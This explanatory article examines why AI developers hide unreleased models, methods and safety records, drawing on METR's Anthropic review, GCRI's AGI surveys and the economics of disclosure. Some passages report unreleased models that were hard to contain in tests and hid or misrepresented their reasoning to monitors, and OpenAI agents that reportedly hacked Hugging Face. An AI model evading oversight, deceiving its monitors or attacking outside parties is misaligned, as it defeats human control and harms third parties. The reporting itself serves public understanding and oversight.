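# Secret AI Projects: Why Developers Hide Their Work, What It Does to Safety, and What Disclosure Could Change

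## What is a secret AI project, and what does it hide?

A secret AI project is an effort to build artificial intelligence (AI) whose developer hides its existence, goals, capabilities, methods or safety record from people with a stake in it. The developer may be a company, a government or a small private group. Most secret projects are probably only partly hidden. For example, a famous company with millions of customers can run a secret project if it does not disclose an unreleased model, how it trained a model, or what went wrong in a safety test.

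The question matters most for frontier developers, which build AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Their newest systems run inside the company first. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected a growing number of advanced systems to run only there, possibly for as long as they are in use.

Secrecy can protect one developer's lead while other people bear part of the risk. Suppose a company has trained a system that speeds up its own research. If it keeps quiet, rivals have no announcement to react to and no product to study, and the company keeps the gain. If the system then slips out of control, or a thief copies it, the harm can reach people who had no chance to prepare or object. Stix and colleagues also worry that a company could gather power in this way without anyone outside noticing. But openness can hurt outsiders as well. Charnock,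 Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a company which reveals a big shift of computing power towards its internal research may push competitors to speed up theirs. The effects of openness therefore depend largely on which facts come out and who learns them.

### What developers hide, and from whom

A developer can hide any of the five things in the definition from the public, rivals, governments, outside researchers or its own staff. That makes 25 combinations, and one project can involve many of them.

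The most basic thing an AI developer can hide is its existence. A stealth company operates without publicly announcing its existence, product or aims. Recursive Superintelligence, a San Francisco start-up that wants to build AI that improves itself, was a stealth company until May 2026, although its investors knew about it and the Financial Times had written about its fundraising in April. The Decoder's *Self-improving AI startup Recursive Superintelligence pulls in $500 million*, which relayed that story, described a four-month-old company of about 20 people that had not officially launched. A month later the company announced itself, with $650 million in funding and the stated goal of recursive self-improvement as the "fastest path to superintelligence". According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, it had still published no concrete technical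 results. NDTV's *When AI Builds AI* does give the general approach, "open-endedness", which is modelled on the way organisms in nature keep adapting to one another, but this description is too general for an outsider to check or copy a system. The launch therefore made the company's existence and goals public but left its capabilities and most of its methods hidden.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is open about its existence and its aim. Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it in June 2024. Its website promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intellect across a broad range of tasks. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* quotes this slogan and cites a reported $8 billion in total funding. The slogan contains no method. If superintelligence is its only product, SSI also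 has little reason to show intermediate results. Stix and colleagues reason that it will then very likely keep every earlier system internal, including any that people might regard as artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most cognitive work). This is an inference from a mission statement, not evidence about what SSI has built so far.

A company can also sell one model and keep a better one private. Anthropic, which sells the Claude models, was doing this in the autumn of 2026, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and learned of three recent unreleased models. It knew them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, but understood that Anthropic used different names internally. Their training had ended between July and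 October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the three as better than any the public has seen.

The same episode shows why it matters whom a developer hides information from. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training, computing power and the results of unreleased models, along with interviews with staff. METR could then publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR therefore saw evidence that rivals and the public did not. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have shown the public this evidence while keeping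 it from rivals, since they can read anything it publishes.

Hiding models can change outsiders' estimates of how fast AI is advancing. In its technical document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, Anthropic estimated that its progress had recently sped up by a factor of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR measured a factor of 1.9 on Anthropic's own benchmark index, and that METR attributed the higher figure to its inclusion of models Anthropic had not yet launched. The difference is small relative to METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi draws a stronger conclusion from the same data. He argues that someone looking only at the public models could still claim there was one jump and otherwise no change of pace, but that the internal models rule this out.

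A developer can keep two versions of a safety record, one public and one private. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez explains that by then the company plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but placed it below a doubling. METR read a private version of the report. In that version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below a doubling and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that the company might plausibly be past a doubling overall. The two versions are consistent, but someone who had read only the public one would have thought the threshold further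 off than Anthropic did. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions five passages in an earlier risk report that METR could read and the public could not.

Governments can also know things about a secret project that the public does not. For example, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

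A company may hide an AI project from its own staff. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose roughly how many employees can use an internal model and how senior they are, because a small group with sole control of a powerful system could misuse it. But limiting staff access is also a safety measure. Stix and colleagues recommend tiers of access based on who needs the system and perhaps on security clearance. Before Anthropic opened its model Claude Mythos Preview to wide internal use, it set aside 24 hours to test whether the model would behave as intended. Most employees presumably had to wait to use the model, but nothing in this case suggests that Anthropic hid its existence from them.

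### Kinds of openness

A developer can be open about some parts of its work and secretive about others, so treating openness as a single scale causes confusion. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes openness about six things: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Source code is the program itself, science covers the algorithms and findings behind it, and data is what the system learns from. Safety techniques are the means of keeping the system under control, capabilities are what it can do, and goals are what the organisation wants to achieve with it. Bostrom calls openness "a vector with multiple dimensions that each admits of degrees", and there is no obvious way to combine a developer's positions on the six into one overall score.

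Openness comes in many degrees. When Bostrom wrote, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their work at conferences and posted papers, and sometimes released their code. That made them open about their science and partly open about their code. He pointed out that a laboratory could go much further by leaving webcams and microphones running so that outsiders could listen to research conversations and management meetings, or by hiring out its employees as consultants to other groups working on the same problem. Nobody seriously expects a company to do this, but by that standard no large AI effort has ever been fully open. Bostrom also noted that a firm can give up trade secrecy and still take out patents, which let everyone read about an invention but restrict who may use it.

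He distinguished between kinds of openness because he expected them to have different effects. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good, whether one cares mainly about people alive today or gives future generations equal weight. He was more worried about openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities, because it could narrow the gap between competitors and leave the front-runner unable to pause for safety work without losing its lead. He favoured a partial openness that lets outsiders contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans and goals. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, had also asked which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed, and found people in AI safety divided on the question. Her title borrows the mathematical term for a set that is both open and closed, and most AI companies are likewise open in some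 ways and closed in others.

SSI is open about its goal, but its slogan reveals nothing that Bostrom would classify as science. Anthropic published its pace of progress but withheld much of the evidence that would explain it.

Bostrom's list does not exactly match the five things a secret project can hide. Source code, science and data all belong under methods. His list omits existence, since it covers what a developer shares once people know the developer exists. Safety techniques are narrower than a safety record, because a company can publish how it trains its models to behave without disclosing how often the training fails.

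Charnock and colleagues divide safety techniques into alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, and safeguards, which catch particular violations by hostile users or a misbehaving model. A company loses little security by describing its alignment practices. Anthropic, for example, has published the "constitution" that sets out how it wants Claude to act. Disclosing the exact design of a monitoring system is riskier, since an attacker, or the model itself, could learn from it what to avoid.

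### Internal deployment

Much of what frontier developers hide concerns internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the organisation that built it. Researchers disagree about which systems count as internally deployed.

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment narrowly, as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". GPT-4 met this definition for the six months that OpenAI had it in house before release. It no longer did once customers had access, even if OpenAI's researchers went on using it exactly as before.

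Charnock and colleagues define internally deployed models as those that a developer uses in house for privileged tasks, meaning work that materially shapes its AI research, its development or its operational infrastructure. Examples include research and engineering on new models, producing training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. They reject the word "exclusively", so a model counts even if customers can also use it. They use "unreleased models" for those that only the developer, or nearly only the developer, can use.

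Two examples show how the narrow and wide definitions differ. OpenAI has said that its research team used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. A version of Codex that customers can also use falls outside the narrow definition but meets the wide one, because debugging a training run is clearly a privileged task. Meta used TestGen-LLM only in house, to help with code for Instagram and Facebook, so it meets the narrow definition, although Stix and colleagues are concerned with far more capable systems. It probably fails the wide definition, since work on a social media app does not obviously shape Meta's AI development.

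The gap may be smaller in practice than these cases suggest. Stix and colleagues define an AI *system* as the trained model together with things such as particular prompts and the databases the model draws on. A company might sell a model with strict limits and run the same model internally without its refusals, connected to tools that no customer has. The internal version is then arguably a distinct system, available only to the developer, so the narrow definition covers it. Charnock and colleagues think it very likely that developers use their unreleased models for privileged tasks, which would bring most of those models under the wide definition.

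The choice of definition matters for secrecy, though. The narrow definition covers systems that outsiders cannot test, which makes it hard to judge what the most advanced model can do or how much harm a thief could do with it. The wide definition also covers hidden uses of publicly known systems. Releasing a model ends much of the secrecy about its capabilities, since anyone can then try it, but doesn't reveal whether the model is writing its successor's training code or how many of its changes a human checks. If a disclosure rule used only the narrow definition, a developer could comply by releasing a model without disclosing the most consequential work the model does.

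### Secrecy and restricted access

Under restricted access, a developer announces a system but limits who may use it. This differs from secrecy because outsiders know the system exists. Before any release of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic published detailed benchmark results and disclosed a significant leap in the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Governments and software companies that read such an announcement can start to prepare and can ask for access.

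A company can also sell access to a chatbot while keeping its training data and methods a trade secret. Subscribers can then discover some of what the system can do, but they learn little about how the company made it.

Restricted access still forces outsiders to take the developer's word for what the system can do, which is a serious problem. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that their own proposals have this weakness, because a reader without access to the internal models and the infrastructure around them can hardly confirm a company's report, and a developer could understate the risks. Outside evaluators can do some of this checking. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest in-house models for a joint assessment of the risks from internal deployment, so at least one outside organisation could test models that were closed to the public.

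## How much frontier AI development is hidden today?

Nobody can count hidden AI projects directly, because well-hidden projects leave no public evidence. The known cases suggest that famous developers hide more of the important work than unknown ones do, although known cases are bound to overrepresent famous developers. Researchers checking an old list of AI projects for gaps found six that had been invisible to the public at the time, all of them small. By contrast, the three unreleased models that METR learned of at Anthropic were better than any the public had seen.

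### Two attempts to count every project

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute has twice tried to list every active project that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72, in 37 countries.

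Both surveys used only public sources. According to GCRI's summary of the 2017 survey, Baum used 11 technical survey papers, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of its conference proceedings, two online lists, keyword searches and what he already knew. Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and took suggestions from readers of the first survey.

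Nearly all of the rise from 45 to 72 projects came from better searching. Fitzgerald and colleagues applied the newer methods to 2017 and found that at least 70 projects had been active that year, so the first survey had missed 25 of them. The table gives their figures for the original list, the corrected list and the 2020 list. They applied the same rules to all three, and a project could state more than one goal.

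| | 2017, original list | 2017, corrected list | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |
| Some code openly available | 25 | 32 | 33 |
| Code available on request | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| No code found | 17 | 35 | 34 |
| Identifiable military links | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Stated goal: benefit humanity | 19 | 33 | 38 |
| Stated goal: advance knowledge | 23 | 28 | 26 |
| Stated goal: profit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
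| No stated goal found | 10 | 17 | 18 |
| Active on AGI safety | 13 | 16 | 18 |
| No position on safety found | 26 | 39 | 38 |

The 2020 survey probably understates how many projects seek profit. For-profit companies at least partly owned 45 of the projects, but only three projects stated profit as a goal, and another three (GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM) explicitly rejected it. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only explicit statements, so a company that planned to sell AGI as a product did not count as seeking profit unless it said so. In its summary of the survey, GCRI writes that many of these companies presumably do seek profit. A company can therefore appear in the survey with a humanitarian goal while keeping its commercial plans private.

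The code figures probably overstate how open projects were, because a project counted as open if any of its AGI-related code was online, even if the rest, including the latest version, was private.

In 2020, 18 of the 72 projects had dedicated safety efforts. Another 12 acknowledged safety concerns without working on them, and four dismissed them. Fitzgerald and colleagues could find no position for the other 38. They took this as strong evidence of widespread neglect but accepted that some projects might do safety work without saying so publicly. Neglect is probably the more common explanation, since 30 of the 72 projects had roughly five full-time staff or fewer, and some of the smallest looked like one person's hobby.

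Even less information is available about military links. Fitzgerald and colleagues found that nine projects had them and two did not, but could not tell for the remaining 61. Most of the known links were grants for basic research. The researchers saw no public sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, but noted that a government might classify such a programme. They excluded secret military projects from their work.

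### What the surveys missed

GCRI describes both totals as lower bounds, and the 25 projects missing from the first list show why. Most of these were not hidden, and Baum could in principle have found 19 of them, but he had not searched the places where small companies and lone programmers announce their projects. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 14 came from Crunchbase and 11 from GitHub.

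The other six were active in 2017 but not publicly visible: Cognitive Science & Solutions, Core AI, DeepBrainz, Mind Simulation, Mindtrace and Olbrain. Each launched its website after 2017, according to the Internet Archive, but the site or another source gave an earlier start date. Some may have been in "stealth mode", while others may just have been slow to put up a website.

Fitzgerald and colleagues infer that about six projects may likewise have been active but invisible in 2020. That estimate is probably too low, even if nothing had changed since 2017. They could find a project hidden in 2017 only if it had become visible by 2020. A project that stayed hidden throughout, or closed without ever launching a website, is missing from both surveys.

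The missing projects were also less open than the ones Baum found. By subtraction, 7 of the 25 had some code openly available, compared with 25 of the original 45. The numbers are small, but the difference is plausible because a project that publishes its code is easier to find. A survey of public sources will therefore tend to overstate how open the field is, as well as understate its size.

A project could also drop out of the count if its team stopped publishing and carried on in private. To count as active, it needed a visible update within a three-year period, although the update did not have to report technical progress. Twelve of Baum's 45 projects had dropped out by 2020, 11 of them for apparent inactivity. One of the 11, DSO-CA, belonged to Singapore's main defence research agency. It probably did end, since its leader had left. Leaders of several academic projects on the list had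 also moved to other work or retired. But Fitzgerald and colleagues could not have determined from public sources whether a defence laboratory had ended a project or only stopped discussing it publicly.

Companies that kept quiet about their aims could stay off the list too. Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, unless they said they were trying to build AGI. The researchers also carefully searched seven large technology companies, including Amazon, Apple and Alibaba, and found no AGI project at any of them. Leaving out deep learning groups with no stated AGI goal was a sensible way to keep the survey manageable in 2020, but it made the count depend on what developers were willing to say.

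Another 39 projects, not counted among the 72, said they were working on AGI but showed little or no sign of doing so. A few may have been doing real work in secret. Others may have used the term only to attract attention.

None of this proves that a large project escaped notice. All but two of the projects new to the 2020 survey were in its two smallest size classes, which cover projects with up to about 15 full-time staff, and none was larger than medium-sized. Fitzgerald and colleagues think the first survey may have caught all the larger projects because they are easier to find. That is plausible, but the results would look the same if a large project had stayed hidden from both surveys.

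### New laboratories with money but few products

A more recent count covers fewer organisations but much more money. The Economist, as cited by Singh, counted 29 "neolabs" founded within two years. These are independent research laboratories, many set up by researchers who left established technology companies. Together they had raised $23 billion, an average of almost $800 million each. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, so at least 19 of the 29 had nothing on sale. Slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration.

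The neolabs are not obviously more closed about their code than the projects of 2020, 46% of which had some code openly available. The comparison is loose because the 2020 list included hobbyists and universities. But more money can now go into a project before outsiders have anything to test.

A laboratory without a product may be too young to have anything worth selling, rather than secretive. Some young laboratories have released products quickly. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, has launched Tinker, a platform for customising AI models. But outsiders can use a product or published code to check a company's claims, and the percentages imply that at least a few of the 29 laboratories, and possibly as many as 14, had neither. Investors and staff may be the only people who know what those laboratories have done with their money.

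### How long models stay unreleased

For companies known to the public, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, the release gap is a better measure of hidden development than a count of organisations. The release gap is the time between a capability first existing inside a developer and its public announcement. Announcement and release often happen together. When they don't, the release date is usually easier to establish, so the table below uses it.

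The Indian Express gives the months when Anthropic finished training each of its three recent models, and mentions a fourth unreleased model from 2022. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI kept GPT-4 in house for six months. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Mills (2026) still described that model as unreleased in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article of 24 November.

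| Model | Earliest dated evidence | Last known status | Time unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | In house before release | Released March 2023 | 6 months |
| Anthropic, "Unreleased 2022" | 2022 | Unreleased, 5 November 2026 | At least 3 years 10 months |
| Anthropic, Model 2 | Training ended July 2026 | Unreleased, 5 November 2026 | 3 to 4 months so far |
| Anthropic, Model 3 | Training ended August–September 2026 | Unreleased, 5 November 2026 | 1 to 3 months so far |
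| Anthropic, Model 4 | Training ended September–October 2026 | Unreleased, 5 November 2026 | Up to 2 months so far |
| OpenAI, mathematics model | Results published 6 October 2026 | Unreleased, 24 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks |

Every gap in the table except GPT-4's had not yet ended when it was measured. The starting dates are also too late, because a model can be useful before its training ends, and OpenAI must have had its mathematics model for some time before it published the results. The table also includes only models that someone chose to reveal, so it is not a representative sample.

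The 2022 model has by far the longest gap, but keeping it private hides little about the frontier because it is almost certainly much weaker than models anyone can now buy. Model 2's gap of three or four months may hide a good deal more. At the pace METR measured on Anthropic's own index, the company makes as much progress in that time as it used to make in six to eight months. This is only a rough guide to what the public was missing, since METR also warned, according to Infobae, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and might exaggerate the real improvement.

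In informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

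Anthropic does not dispute that better models existed. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish also acknowledged that outsiders and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast progress is speeding up, because most research happens inside the frontier companies. His post is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in the company's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed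 the company's early-warning threshold.

METR negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly how much is missing, which is unusual. It helps that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it free access to their models.

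The assessment covered only Anthropic. We know about Models 2, 3 and 4 because the company gave METR access and allowed it to mention them. A developer that had refused would look less secretive in the table above, so the length of each company's list is a poor guide to which company hides more.

### What insiders say about OpenAI and Anthropic

Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make these safe enough to release. Many employees, they said, no longer believed that safe release was possible. They also said the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced had sometimes hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or misrepresented it.

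Some of the disagreement was about whether to release future frontier models at all. Some favored keeping them for internal use and letting outsiders benefit through products for business, science or mathematics. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models. If either company kept its models internal, its release gap would become indefinite, and the public would learn about its best systems mainly from what they produced.

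The companies said much less on the record. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security work. These replies are compatible with what the anonymous sources said, but neither company confirmed how large the gap is or that it had lost control of a model in testing.

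Some of the sources' claims are better supported than others. METR's work independently supports the claim that Anthropic had better models than it had released, and the mathematical results show that OpenAI had at least one strong unreleased model. The claim that the unreleased models were "far more powerful" is harder to judge, because Mills gives no scores or dates, and someone who works with a new model every day may be easily impressed or alarmed. The claim that the models are nearly impossible to control has the least outside support. Two dozen sources is a lot for a story of this kind, but worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, and some of the sources were outside the companies.

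### When the developer does not know either

An incident can stay out of public view without anyone deciding to hide it. Mills lists the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, among the serious safety events that unreleased models caused in 2026. The attack took place on 11–13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which it published on 26 August.

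If this account is right, OpenAI did not know about its part in the attack until a week after it ended, so its silence during that week is not evidence of concealment. The 37 days between the discovery and the technical report are harder to interpret. An investigation of that size takes time, but a company may also want time to prepare for bad publicity, and the dates fit both explanations. The victim told the public about the attack before OpenAI had worked out who was responsible. If the agents had misbehaved only on OpenAI's own computers, there would have been no victim to report it.

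## Why do companies hide their work from rivals?

AI companies hide their work from rivals mainly because an idea that took years to find can be easy to copy. But a company that keeps everything secret will struggle to raise money, hire researchers and win customers, so large developers mostly announce what their systems can do and withhold how they built them. They also withhold some failures that no rival could use, more because of regulators, courts and the press than competition.

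### The value of a head start

Google researchers invented and published the transformer, the design behind most of today's AI tools. Google was then late to profit from it, as Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out. OpenAI built GPT-4 on the same design without having to discover it.

A rival gains most from learning which of several approaches works. Suppose there are ten plausible ways to make a model better at long tasks, only one works, and each takes three months to test. A rival that tests them one at a time will need five or six tests on average, or about 16 months. If the first company publishes its method, the rival needs only three months, so publishing shortens the first company's lead by more than a year. If it announces only that its model has improved, rivals learn that a solution exists, but they still have to search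 for it. A rival with enough computing power to test all ten at once will take three months either way. Hiding the method therefore protects a company more from small rivals than from the largest ones.

Some advantages are hard to copy even when rivals know about them. When OpenAI launched GPT-4, its researcher Ryan Lowe said that feedback from ChatGPT users had helped improve the model (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). Knowing this would not give a competitor those users' feedback.

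Rivals can also use research papers to find people to hire, because papers list their authors. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft had been poaching staff from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, with cash-heavy offers. Current and former staff also attributed departures to low morale, frustration with Google's place in the AI race and the appeal of owning shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. Publication therefore probably explains only a small part of the departures.

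Departing staff take knowledge with them, which limits what secrecy can achieve. In *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Albergotti (2026) reports often hearing from people at top AI laboratories that talent moves between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, disagrees and thinks the retreat from open research has slowed the field, though he did not say by how much. Both views could be partly right, since a new employee can quickly share the main idea but may need months to rebuild everything that made it work.

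### Trade secrets and patents

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually until 20 years after the application. In return, the owner must publish a description that would let a skilled person reproduce the invention. A trade secret has no time limit, but it doesn't protect against a rival who makes the same discovery independently.

Patents offer weak protection for many AI training methods. A rival could read the patent and use the method inside its own data centre, where the owner would have little chance of noticing. Even if the owner did notice, the method might be out of date before a court ruled on the case. A patent is more useful for a drug or a chip, because the owner can buy the rival's product and examine it.

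Companies in other industries also often prefer secrecy. In *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000) surveyed 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing. On average, the laboratories reported that being first was effective in protecting 53% of their new products, secrecy 51% and patents 35%. For new manufacturing processes, the figures were 51% for secrecy and 23% for patents. Laboratories that had decided against a patent often said that rivals could easily invent around it, or that the application would reveal too much.

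The survey dates from 1994 and did not cover AI companies. But a training method is much more like a manufacturing process than a product, because customers see only what it produces. If the comparison holds, AI companies have even more reason than most to choose secrecy.

### When silence counts as bad news

A company that keeps quiet has to consider what people will infer from its silence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that silence can greatly harm a company when disclosure is free. Their argument assumes that the company knows how good its technology is and can prove it, and that investors know both of these things.

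Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* explains the argument using students' grades, but it works equally well for companies. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10 and investors pay whatever quality they expect. If only companies above 9 disclose, the silent ones have an average quality of 4.5, so investors pay 4.5 for each of them. Every silent company above 4.5 now does better by disclosing. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.25, and more companies have a reason to disclose. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until nearly every company has disclosed and investors assume that any still silent is among the worst.

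Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a cost of disclosure can keep companies from disclosing information. The cost might be the expense of an audit or a proprietary cost, which is what a company loses when rivals learn from its disclosure. If the cost is *c*, a company of quality *x* that discloses is left with *x* − *c*, while a company that stays silent is valued at the average quality of all the silent companies.

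Let *T* be the cut-off above which companies disclose. Those that stay silent range from 0 to *T* and average *T*/2. A company at the cut-off does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*.

| Cost of disclosing (*c*) | Cut-off (2*c*) | Companies that disclose | What investors pay for a silent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 80% | 1 |
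| 2 | 4 | 60% | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 20% | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | none | 5 |

When disclosure costs 2, companies of quality above 4 disclose. When it costs 5, no company has a reason to disclose, because even one of quality 10 would be left with 5, the same as if it had kept quiet. Investors also judge silence less harshly as the cost rises, because they know that good companies are keeping quiet too.

Disclosure leaves the companies poorer as a group. At a cost of 2, investors still pay an average of 5 per company, because higher prices for good companies are balanced by lower prices for silent ones. But 60% of the companies each pay 2 to disclose, an average loss of 1.2 across all companies. Companies would do better on average if they could commit in advance to silence. Smith points out that society might not, because when the cost is proprietary, other companies learn something useful from the disclosure.

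Rivals usually gain more from copying a better method, so a fixed cost of disclosure is not very realistic for AI. Suppose instead that a company that discloses loses a share *k* of its quality *x*, leaving it with (1 − *k*)*x*. A company at any cut-off *T* then compares (1 − *k*)*T* from disclosing with *T*/2 from staying silent. If *k* is below ½, disclosing is always better, so everyone discloses. If *k* is above ½, even the best company would keep less than the 5 it could get by staying silent, so nobody discloses. A small change in how much rivals can learn could therefore move a whole industry from openness to secrecy.

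The same company can disclose some facts and hide others, because *k* differs from fact to fact. Rivals learn little from a test score about how to match it, so its *k* is low. Publishing a full training recipe might give away most of the company's lead. If every company keeps its recipe secret to protect its lead, investors can't infer from the secrecy that any particular recipe is bad.

Announcing progress can even help a company against its competitors. Smith explains that when good news for one company is bad news for its competitors, announcing it may lead them to produce less, which gives the company a second reason to announce it. This may not work in AI, where a competitor might respond by working faster.

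### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind keep back

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes the model's scores on dozens of exams, including a simulated bar exam on which GPT-4 placed around the top 10% of test takers. But OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computing power, and how it assembled the training data and trained the model, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

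Competition seems to have been the more important reason. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn that the company was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He expected safety to become an important reason later, once models could easily do great harm.

A company can display an achievement without giving away the method, as OpenAI did with a graph in the GPT-4 report. OpenAI had predicted part of GPT-4's performance from much smaller models, some trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computing power. The graph shows how accurate the prediction was, but OpenAI scaled the axis for computing power so that GPT-4 sat at exactly 1, so readers couldn't learn from it how much computing power the company had used.

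Google DeepMind had a much stronger tradition of publishing, but by 2025 it had restricted what its researchers could publish. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* relays a Financial Times report in which current and former staff said managers could delay papers for up to six months and block others completely. The restrictions covered sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models. DeepMind replied that it still shared a lot of research but acknowledged that its policy had changed. In January 2026, Hassabis told Albergotti that commercial pressure meant some research "can't be shared quite as openly anymore".

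DeepMind still publishes science. In September 2026, according to Fortune, it released AI predictions of the effect of each of the 9 billion possible single-letter changes to human DNA. Such a release can win scientific credit without necessarily helping anyone build a competitor to Gemini.

OpenAI now publishes a little about its training data because European law requires it. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company ticked the highest box for the amount of text, "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). It named just one public dataset, Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. The form also calls for a summary of the most relevant domain names from which the company collected data, but OpenAI listed only broad types of site, such as research repositories and government resources. Outsiders can learn some new things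 from the summary, such as that OpenAI used GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 to generate training data for Astra, but a competitor could not get close to rebuilding the dataset from it.

The company is more open about its tests. It published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on the model's safety, on the day Astra launched. Six days later it added a warning that a lack of failures in its tests does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

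This pattern extends well beyond these two companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. The companies revealed least about training data, computing power, and how their models are used and what effects they have. They usually disclosed tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. OpenAI lost 14 points and Google lost 6. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the list of companies, but some companies had clearly become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

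IBM scored 95 for transparency, which counts against the idea that competition forces AI companies into secrecy. Wan and colleagues conclude from the wide range of scores that transparency depends mostly on how much priority a company gives it. They are probably partly right, but IBM also has less to lose from disclosure than OpenAI or Google, since its models are not at the frontier and rivals have less reason to copy them.

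### Failures that would not help a rival

Companies are often unwilling to publish even facts that rivals cannot use, so rivals are not the only reason for secrecy. According to the Financial Times report on DeepMind, managers also held back papers that made Gemini look worse than competing models. OpenAI could have copied little of use from such a result, but Google's customers might have cared about it.

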